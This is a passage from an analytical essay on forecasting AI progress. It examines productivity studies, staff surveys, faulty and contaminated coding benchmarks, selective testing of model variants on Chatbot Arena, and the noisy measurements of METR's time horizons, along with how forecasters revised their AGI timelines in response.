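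A stronger model has made less visible difference in ordinary programming. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 became available, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the interruption as a natural experiment, comparing 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used only Opus 4.8. Most of the 297 switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 percentage points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The share of their proposed code changes that entered the project within a week was only 1.4 points higher with Fable 5, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also found that developers who moved to newer models at other times in 2026 completed 2.4% more changes per week than developers who didn't switch, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%.

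Those results fit Valentine's complaint, but the measure would miss many kinds of improvement. About 93% of the developers' changes were already being accepted before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for a rise. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% had been accepted by the same person who wrote them, so acceptance is weak evidence of quality. A better model could also have saved time or produced better code without altering the count. The study is good evidence only against a large jump in the number of finished changes.

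### Asking staff how much AI helps

Outsiders can't run trials on models that a company hasn't released, so they have to rely on what its staff say. Self-reports are also the easiest evidence to collect on released models. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were 1.4x to 2x. METR saw reasons to doubt that the gain was so large.

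Developers' survey answers about AI uplift are hard to interpret because "uplift" can mean several things, and a developer could honestly report any of them. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks, which people would have done without AI, from uplift on new tasks, which they do now that they have it. Uplift in the value of their work should fall between the two. Suppose a developer used to spend eight hours a day fixing bugs, and AI makes bug-fixing 1.25 times as fast. She now spends four hours on bugs and four on dashboards that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Her uplift on old tasks is 1.25x. Her new workday would have taken 45 hours without AI, so her uplift on new tasks is 5.6x. But she would never have spent 40 hours on those dashboards. If they are worth as much to her as eight hours of unaided bug-fixing, her uplift in value is about 1.6x.

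Staff at Anthropic have reported much larger gains than the workers in METR's survey. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that their output with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, was about four times what it would have been without AI.

In Redwood Research's April 2026 article *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considered how such a productivity gain would change his timelines. He took a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its current AI tools and having no AI but technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. If he came to believe Anthropic had achieved this, his median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away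 to about 1.3.

Greenblatt estimates that staff working four times as fast would make overall AI progress about 1.75x as fast. He assumes that the rate of AI research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so research would go about 2.15x as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to such research and the rest to larger training runs, which lowers the overall speedup to 1.75x. The exponent on labour is uncertain, and he also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give overall speedups of 1.3x and 2.1x.

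Faster progress accounts for only part of the revision, however. Greenblatt would move his date mainly because a fourfold gain would show that current models were closer to the milestone than he had thought. He guessed the actual gain was about 1.55x, which by the same formula speeds up AI progress by 1.2x. Going from 1.2x to 1.75x would by itself shorten a four-year wait to about 2.7 years. The rest of the drop to 1.3 years comes from a changed view of what the models can already do.

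A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the survey compared Mythos Preview with having no AI, whereas existing timelines presumably already allow for help from earlier models. They do, but a fourfold gain would still be far above what Greenblatt had allowed for. The commenter also suspected that no claim by Anthropic would convince Greenblatt, who replied that he had other sources, such as conversations with Anthropic employees and his own use of the model. His 1.55x estimate is therefore also partly an impression, though of a more carefully defined quantity.

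The developers in METR's trial overestimated their speedup by a factor of 1.5, which would turn a reported 4x into about 2.7x. Greenblatt's guess implies a larger discount, by a factor of 2.6. The remaining gap could come from respondents counting as output work that they would never have done by hand.

In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company had used in its February risk report to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Surveys that show AI falling short warrant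 as much caution as surveys that show large gains.

Records of completed work don't depend on developers' possibly mistaken beliefs, but they still need interpreting. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 note on METR's site, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise implied an uplift above 2x for individual researchers from coding agents alone. Outsiders can rarely check such estimates against the company's own records. Even in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

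### Karpathy's reversal

Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, changed his mind about AI agents in about two months. In October 2025 he said in an interview that agents "just don't work". He thought they lacked a functioning memory and couldn't handle complex computer tasks reliably, and he expected a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he did about 80% of his coding by hand in November and left about 80% of it to agents in December. At the end of December, Business Today (2025) reported a post in which he said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He later said, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

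Benchmarks showed no comparable break. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, and that it continued at that pace. A few months earlier, many people had seen GPT-5 as a flop, although it was on trend. Wiblin credits the change in mood in December to Claude Opus 4.5. As models improved, they became less likely to make a mistake at any one step of a long task, until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself.

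Steady improvement in agents can suddenly change developers' habits. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and has 50 steps, and a mistake at any step can ruin it. Delegating it takes 30 minutes for instructions and checking, plus the full 60 if the agent fails.

| Chance of error per step | Agent succeeds | Average time if delegated |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13% | 82 minutes |
| 2% | 36% | 68 minutes |
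| 1% | 61% | 54 minutes |
| 0.5% | 78% | 43 minutes |

Each row halves the error rate. Going from 4% to 2% makes no difference to a sensible user, who does the task by hand either way, but going from 2% to 1% makes delegation worthwhile. Scores on a benchmark of such tasks would rise both times, while someone deciding whether to use the agent would notice only the second improvement. Something similar could explain Valentine's disappointing months, if the new models improved at the work but remained below the level his tool needed.

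Karpathy's reversal therefore isn't good evidence that AI progress sped up in December 2025, but it does help date when agents became useful to an expert programmer, which benchmark scores alone couldn't establish. It also counts against a view that many people in the industry held in October, that agents would need a major advance such as continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) before they could do significant work. Wiblin saw no progress on any of the supposed obstacles, and agents became useful for programming anyway. Forecasters who had added years to their timelines to allow for such an advance had reason to remove some of those years, at least for coding milestones. Other kinds of work may still require such an advance.

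### What users notice

Valentine and Karpathy both described faults that few benchmarks measure. Even after his change of mind, Karpathy complained that agents built on wrong assumptions without checking them, rarely asked for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do. Developers in METR's trial said that the AI didn't know or use the unwritten conventions of their projects. An automatic check can pass code with any of these faults. The gap between benchmark scores and satisfactory work persisted in late 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that the organisation expects of an employee, even though the six included the two highest-ranked models on its capabilities index.

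A forecaster can use such observations to identify what models still have to learn before they reach a milestone, but not to estimate how long that will take. The October complaints about agents would have been a poor basis for predicting how agents would perform in December.

Users can also mistake a pleasant manner for intelligence. In a March 2025 essay that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Thane Ruthenis suspected this was the main reason so many people loved the October update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ruthenis had made a similar mistake with Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports. Its summaries at first seemed dense and intelligent, but most turned out to be filler, and they stopped impressing him once he could recognise it. A developer can therefore inflate users' impressions by improving a model's personality, much as tuning to a test inflates a score. First impressions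 are the most vulnerable to this, and they circulate in the days after a release, when people are deciding whether to revise their timelines.

Valentine noticed the problem because a false alarm wasted his customers' time. The other security developer who replied to him caught it automatically. That developer's team required the model to supply an input that would trigger each flaw it reported, then ran the program to confirm that the input reached the relevant line of code.

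## SWE-bench Verified and Chatbot Arena: leaked answers and tuning to the test

SWE-bench Verified also marks answers by running code. It was long the standard measure of AI coding, and companies reported their scores on it in most of their model launches. Its 500 problems are real bugs from twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests the model doesn't see. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model has to pass all of them.

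OpenAI put SWE-bench Verified together in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. But Epoch AI found that the remaining problems mostly measured the ability to fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to stop too.

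### OpenAI's audit

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the test. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

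In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't include. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

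These 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If they are close to impossible, a model that has never seen the answers is unlikely to score much above 84%.

Models had been trained on some of the answers, though. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't specified in the task description, yet GPT-5.2's reasoning included a note that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models' memory of every problem, with up to 15 turns for each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini could do so when given only a task's identification number.

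This proves that the answers had leaked, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leaks added to scores. They probably matter most for the highest scores, because the original fix contains the unstated details that the faulty tests require. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. At that score, the model failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had called faulty. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or the engineers may have labeled some fair problems faulty.

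OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but the recommendation didn't last. The best score on the public part of that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were also broken. Some of these faults raised models' scores because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass.

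### Would maintainers merge the code?

OpenAI's audit looked for correct code that the tests reject, while METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) looked for code that passes the tests but that a project wouldn't want. METR recruited four maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project's code) from three of the twelve projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, without knowing who or what had written the code.

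The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

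Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the bug. METR doesn't treat the rejections as proof of a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review.

Whether the gap is growing matters more for a timeline than its size. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is strong evidence that the benchmark overstated how useful the models were, but weak evidence that it overstated how fast they improved.

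METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests reject acceptable solutions. METR had maintainers review failed solutions to 27 problems, and they found only one problem where the tests had rejected an acceptable solution. But OpenAI had deliberately picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. Maintainers may also reject working code for its style, in which case METR wouldn't count the failed test as a mistake. Both results can be right, though 27 problems are too few to rule out that OpenAI's figure is too high.

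### What AI 2027's missed forecast was worth

AI 2027, published in April 2025, forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the best actual score at 74.5% and called progress on this benchmark surprisingly slow. The size of the shortfall depends on which score is used, because some companies also publish a higher figure, for which the model makes several attempts and a scoring program picks one. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

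| Scores counted | When AI 2027 came out | Best by summer 2025 | Share of the predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's grading | 72% | 74.5% | 19% |
| Leaderboard scores, as read in July 2025 | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Several attempts, one selected | 70.3% | 80.2% | 67% |

The middle row comes from *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025), in which wingspan asked what the shortfall meant for the rest of the scenario. If the early milestones were taking twice as long as forecast and the later ones did too, self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 instead of 2027. wingspan called this highly speculative. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied that people should lengthen their timelines slightly in response to the results, but that a few early data points couldn't justify much more.

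OpenAI's audit, published seven months later, makes the miss look even less informative. Suppose a forecaster gave AI 2027's pace a 50% probability. If the test were sound, they might expect models to miss the 85% mark with a probability of 40% at that pace and 90% at a slower one, so the miss would lower their forecast to 31%. If faulty problems keep almost any honest score below 85%, those two probabilities might be 90% and 98%, and the miss would lower the forecast only to 48%.

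That calculation uses only the fact that the score was below 85%. The best score was also about nine points below the 84% ceiling, so models were still failing some sound problems. But a model that scored 72% by solving only sound problems had already solved 86% of them, which left little room to improve, and the last few problems are usually the hardest.

Leaked answers, on the other hand, should have helped models reach 85%, so the failure is a slightly worse sign. On balance, Lifland's small revision still looks about right, and doubling the timeline would have been far too much. The scenario's other numerical forecast for mid-2025 was 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer use. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, a model beat that score about a month late.

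Other forecasters made the same mistake about SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%. The actual figure was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems caused the miss, because it had estimated the error rate at 5–10% and the many models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems. However, OpenAI's audit implies an error rate of 16%, and some of the 87% could be remembered answers or lucky guesses. Epoch AI nonetheless advised forecasters as a group not to revise their views much because of the miss.

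The same uncertainty about the highest achievable score makes very high scores hard to use. When Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, a commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted the result into a time horizon, based on how long the original fixes had taken. The 50% horizon was 34.4 hours, against 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 80.8% two months earlier. That is 2.5 doublings in two months, compared with about half a doubling on METR's trend since 2023. The commenter had never published the method, because without knowing the highest achievable score "the derived time horizons could really be anything". *How good is Mythos?* compared the model with the trend on many benchmarks and found it ahead by a month or two on average. The largest lead, about three months, was on SWE-bench Pro, where memorised answers were a concern.

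### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, so it has no answer key to leak. Anyone can type in a question, read the replies of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score like a chess rating, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Since users keep asking new questions, a model can't memorise the test, but a company can still tune a model to please the voters.

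When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), reported a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That put it second on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Users then noticed that the downloadable version was different, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported. The Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was customised to appeal to human voters (Willison reproduces the statement). It also added the public version to the leaderboard. According to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, that version came 32nd, behind models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had been out for months.

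Long, neatly formatted answers explain only part of the difference. When the Arena's scores were adjusted for length and formatting, the customised model fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Either Meta's tuning also pleased voters in other ways, or the two versions differed in more than style. Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

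Weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the month before launch, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. Companies could try many versions and publish only the score of the one they chose. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

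Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because each score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Arena objected in *Our response* that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their margins of error, around 20 points each way, overlapped. That is true, but a company that can choose which copy to publish still benefits from the noise.

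The two sides gave very different figures for the size of the gain. One passage in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. The last column below shows how widely the variants' scores would have to be spread to produce each gain, if they follow a bell curve.

| Estimate | Variants tested | Gain from picking the best | Standard deviation required |
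|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, first figure | 10 | 100 points | 65 points |
| Singh and colleagues, second figure | 20 | 50 points | 27 points |
| Arena | 50 | 11 points | 5 points |

The Arena objected that the paper's simulation used an arbitrary spread in scores, which determined the result. Its own simulation used real votes but assumed that all the variants were identical, so their scores differed only by luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the Arena's objection, argues that real differences between variants shouldn't count as bias, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". Voting also continues after a model's release, which cancels out any luck in its first score.

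That defence doesn't help a forecaster who reads the score as a measure of general ability, though it works for someone who wants to know which chatbot people prefer. If a company picks the one of 27 variants that voters like best, new votes will confirm the preference, but the score can still overstate the model's ability at everything else. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data and saw its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena questions, rise from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to its own leaderboard, but the direction of the effect is still what one would expect from tuning to a test.

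The Arena promised to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in if a company had tested more than ten variants at once. Willison thought the Arena's first public reply had avoided the main issue, that companies could hide the scores of all the variants they dropped.

Llama 4's inflated score should have changed few AGI timelines because it was never the highest. A forecaster who tracked the best model saw the same number before and after the correction, which mostly changed Meta's position relative to its rivals. Selective testing by the leading companies is a bigger worry, but it mainly shifts the level of the scores. If variants' scores have a standard deviation of 27 points, testing 27 variants instead of one raises the expected best score by about 54 points, while testing 100 adds only 14 more. Once all the leading companies test many variants, selective testing does little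 to exaggerate the rate of improvement.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

The most direct way to estimate how much leaked answers raise scores is to write new questions of the same difficulty and test models on them. The drop in score from the old questions to the new ones gives an estimate of the effect.

GSM1k is the best-known early check for leaked answers. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote this set of over a thousand new school maths problems to match GSM8K, a popular test that had been public for years. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Contamination had raised some models' scores, but it wasn't the main reason for the best ones.

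A lower score on new questions measures contamination only if they are as hard as the old ones. A commenter on wingspan's post suggested SWE-bench-Live as a cleaner alternative to SWE-bench Verified. Its top score was 19%, compared with about 75% on SWE-bench Verified. That gap doesn't measure the effect of contamination, because SWE-bench-Live's tasks may be harder and, as the commenter pointed out, the newer reasoning models hadn't been tested on it.

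In 2026, while preparing the system card for Mythos Preview (the report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic found that the model's training data contained most of the questions and answers from CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Staff then rewrote 100 of the questions so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed roughly the same, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. So a model's training data can contain the answers without noticeably raising its score.

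With 100 questions, though, the test could easily miss a small effect. For a model that gets around 86% right, chance alone would often produce a five-point gap between two sets of that size. The rewritten questions may also have been slightly easier. And Anthropic was testing its own model, although it got the same result for two competitors' models.

This kind of check isn't possible for some benchmarks. Anthropic found many of the images from another test, MMMU-Pro, in its training data, couldn't write enough equivalent questions, and left the result out of the system card. For the SWE-bench tests, it had a Claude model compare each attempted solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised. Removing the flagged problems, 8–15% of each benchmark, reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The lead had been 13 points on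 SWE-bench Verified and 24 on SWE-bench Pro, so recognisable copying explains only a small part of it. This filter would miss cases where the model remembered the idea behind a fix but wrote different code.

A simpler safeguard is to use questions that didn't exist when the training data was collected. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after the cutoff for Mythos Preview's data. The model scored 97.6% on the exam's six problems, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%, a jump too large for leaked answers to explain. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models, but the third, from Google, found no fault with 58 of the 60 solutions.

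### Problems that nobody had solved

Even new exam questions resemble old ones, and the people who write them know the answers. The answer to an open research problem can't have leaked, because nobody knows it. In 2026 AI systems solved a number of open problems in mathematics, including some famous ones.

Tuning to the test is also less of a worry with famous math problems. Mathematicians posed them long before anyone thought of testing AI on them, so no company could have shaped the problems to suit its models. Companies can still choose which successes to announce, so a list of solved problems doesn't show how often attempts failed.

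These solutions count against the suspicion that AI progress comes mostly from memorising answers, because a model that could only recall answers couldn't have produced them. Models may use methods they learned from published papers, as mathematicians do.

The results are much weaker evidence about general ability. We would expect success in mathematics whether AI will soon do nearly all intellectual work or will excel only where answers are easy to check, so the likelihood ratio between these two views is close to 1. A correct proof is finished once a checker accepts it, and a system can make thousands of failed attempts using nothing but computing power. Much other work has no such checker. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the code that had passed every test, often for reasons that no test covered. A solved problem also doesn't show how much computing power or human guidance the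 solution needed. A forecaster would have to know this to estimate how soon AI could do the same for ordinary research.

The mathematical results should therefore move some forecasts much more than others. They are strong evidence for early dates on milestones that consist of well-defined problems with checkable answers, including parts of AI research. TED-AI, which requires AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also depends on work that nobody can check as easily, and forecasters still need evidence of how AI performs on that work.

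## GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6: revising on a noisy measurement

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, close to the long-run trend. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lengthened his timeline anyway. At the start of 2025, he had put the probability of AI that could fully automate AI research and development at 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

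### Why an on-trend result lengthened a timeline

Greenblatt had thought progress in 2025 might be very fast. AI companies were training much larger models and greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. If both had worked well, the best models might have reached a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was about 1.8 doublings short of that. Greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Even that speed-up could have been a single jump when o3 came out.

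A forecast made before a result already includes some chance that progress will be faster than the trend. If the result is on trend, that chance shrinks. The table below shows this with invented numbers.

| Pace of progress | Probability before | Chance of an on-trend result | Probability after | Automation by start of 2029 | Automation by start of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 30% | 20% | 11% | 60% | 85% |
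| On trend | 60% | 80% | 86% | 10% | 40% |
| Stalling | 10% | 20% | 4% | 0% | 5% |

Greenblatt lowered his probability of automation by 2029 from 24% to 15%, and by 2033 from 50% to 44%. The 2029 probability fell more because it depends heavily on very fast progress. He also counted 2025 as evidence that AI progress wasn't about to level off. He saw a reasonable case that this should raise his probability for 2033, but thought the lack of unusually fast progress outweighed it.

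To reason about 2029, he first estimated when AI would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days, which would put that milestone four years away. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require doublings every 96 days, which he considered about 25% likely. After the milestone, he expected AI to need substantially more than a year to automate research engineering, and perhaps another 3 to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research.

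The evidence against very fast progress later turned out to be weaker than it had seemed. METR's original interval for GPT-5's time horizon was 68 to 281 minutes, well short of the eight hours Greenblatt had looked for as a sign of fast progress. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizon on its enlarged suite at 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480 minutes, the upper end of which is exactly eight hours. Greenblatt had also looked for near-saturation of SWE-bench Verified, but that benchmark's faulty problems made this harder to reach.

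Greenblatt's revision drew on the whole year's releases, but a commenter asked whether he was reading too much into one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. OpenAI's next model in the series to get a METR estimate, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which METR also called on-trend.

### GPT-5 as a flop

Many people took GPT-5 as a sign that progress was stalling. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* treated the launch as more than a product misstep, citing a plateau in AI as one reason. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* describes the first reactions on X as mostly disappointment, with some people lengthening their timelines. Its writer had expected a jump as big as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some complaints had little to do with capability. Futurism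 reported that users attached to the previous model's warm, flattering tone found GPT-5 "cold".

On METR's original suite, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes. GPT-5, released 29 months later, had one 25 times as long, which is one doubling every six months. But OpenAI had already released most of that progress under other names. Its o3 model had reached 94 minutes in April 2025, so people who had been using o3 saw the horizon grow by only about half. Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-5*, thought the improvement from GPT-4 Turbo to o3 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

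Greenblatt and the disappointed users revised their timelines in the same direction, but for nearly opposite reasons. Someone who believed AI had stalled should have cut the probability for 2033 heavily, whereas Greenblatt cut his by five points.

### The measurement of Claude Opus 4.6

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for the coming year. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

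Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. METR's estimate of its time horizon, corrected in early March, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Opus 4.6 would be hardly better than Opus 4.5 if the true value were at the low end, and already far beyond Cotra's 80th percentile for December if it were at the high end.

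The interval was so wide mainly because METR was running out of tasks that were too hard for the best models. The suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved many of the longest ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

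Running the same tasks more often doesn't help much. If repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts in METR's data would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were, so further attempts at a task mostly give the same result as the first.

Failures on easy tasks also distort the estimate. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

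The interval also leaves out error in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Most of the longest tasks have only guessed times. The tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose length somebody overestimated, which probably makes the best models' estimated horizons too long.

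METR tried several reasonable alternatives, which gave these estimates for Opus 4.6:

| Way of estimating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Before METR corrected its curve-fitting | about 14.5 hours |
| After the correction | 12 hours |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

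The last figure is barely above Opus 4.5's five hours, although the same adjustments might lower Opus 4.5's estimate too. The noise correction is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out that it should be zero.

METR suspects that the figure for private tasks is low because a handful of tasks can greatly affect the result, rather than because answers to the public tasks had leaked. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on a few public machine learning tasks, going from 0% to 100% on one of them. But Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also strong on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere.

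The 80% horizon is even less settled. METR's alternative curves raise it by up to 100% for recent models. But *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% figures are roughly ten times too high, because the method doesn't model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

### Why Cotra revised anyway

Cotra looked at the individual tasks rather than taking the 12-hour figure literally. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the measured horizons suggested.

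Her forecast was for the end of the year, which left ten months for further progress. The table shows what three possible horizons for Opus 4.6 would grow to over those ten months at three of METR's doubling times.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 207 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 15 hours | 26 hours | 57 hours |
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 33 hours | 60 hours | 128 hours |
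| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 183 hours | 330 hours | 704 hours |

Only one of the nine results is below 24 hours, so the measurement, though very imprecise, was enough to show that Cotra's median was too low. It gave much less support to any particular replacement. Her new guess of over 100 hours requires either the fastest doubling time or a true horizon well above 12 hours, and she based it partly on the feats outside the suite.

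Her timeline moved much less than her forecast for the benchmark. In January she had put a 10% probability on AI research being fully automated by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, and after Opus 4.6 she thought 10% was about right again. She expected full automation to require research judgement and creativity as well as software engineering, and thought it much more likely within three or five years.

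METR's existing suite can't show whether 24 or 100 hours was the better forecast, because even Cotra's original median was above the 16 hours beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. Extending the suite is expensive and slow. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, and few experienced programmers could spare several weeks. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat* says that the existing, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years to collect.

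### Greenblatt's second revision

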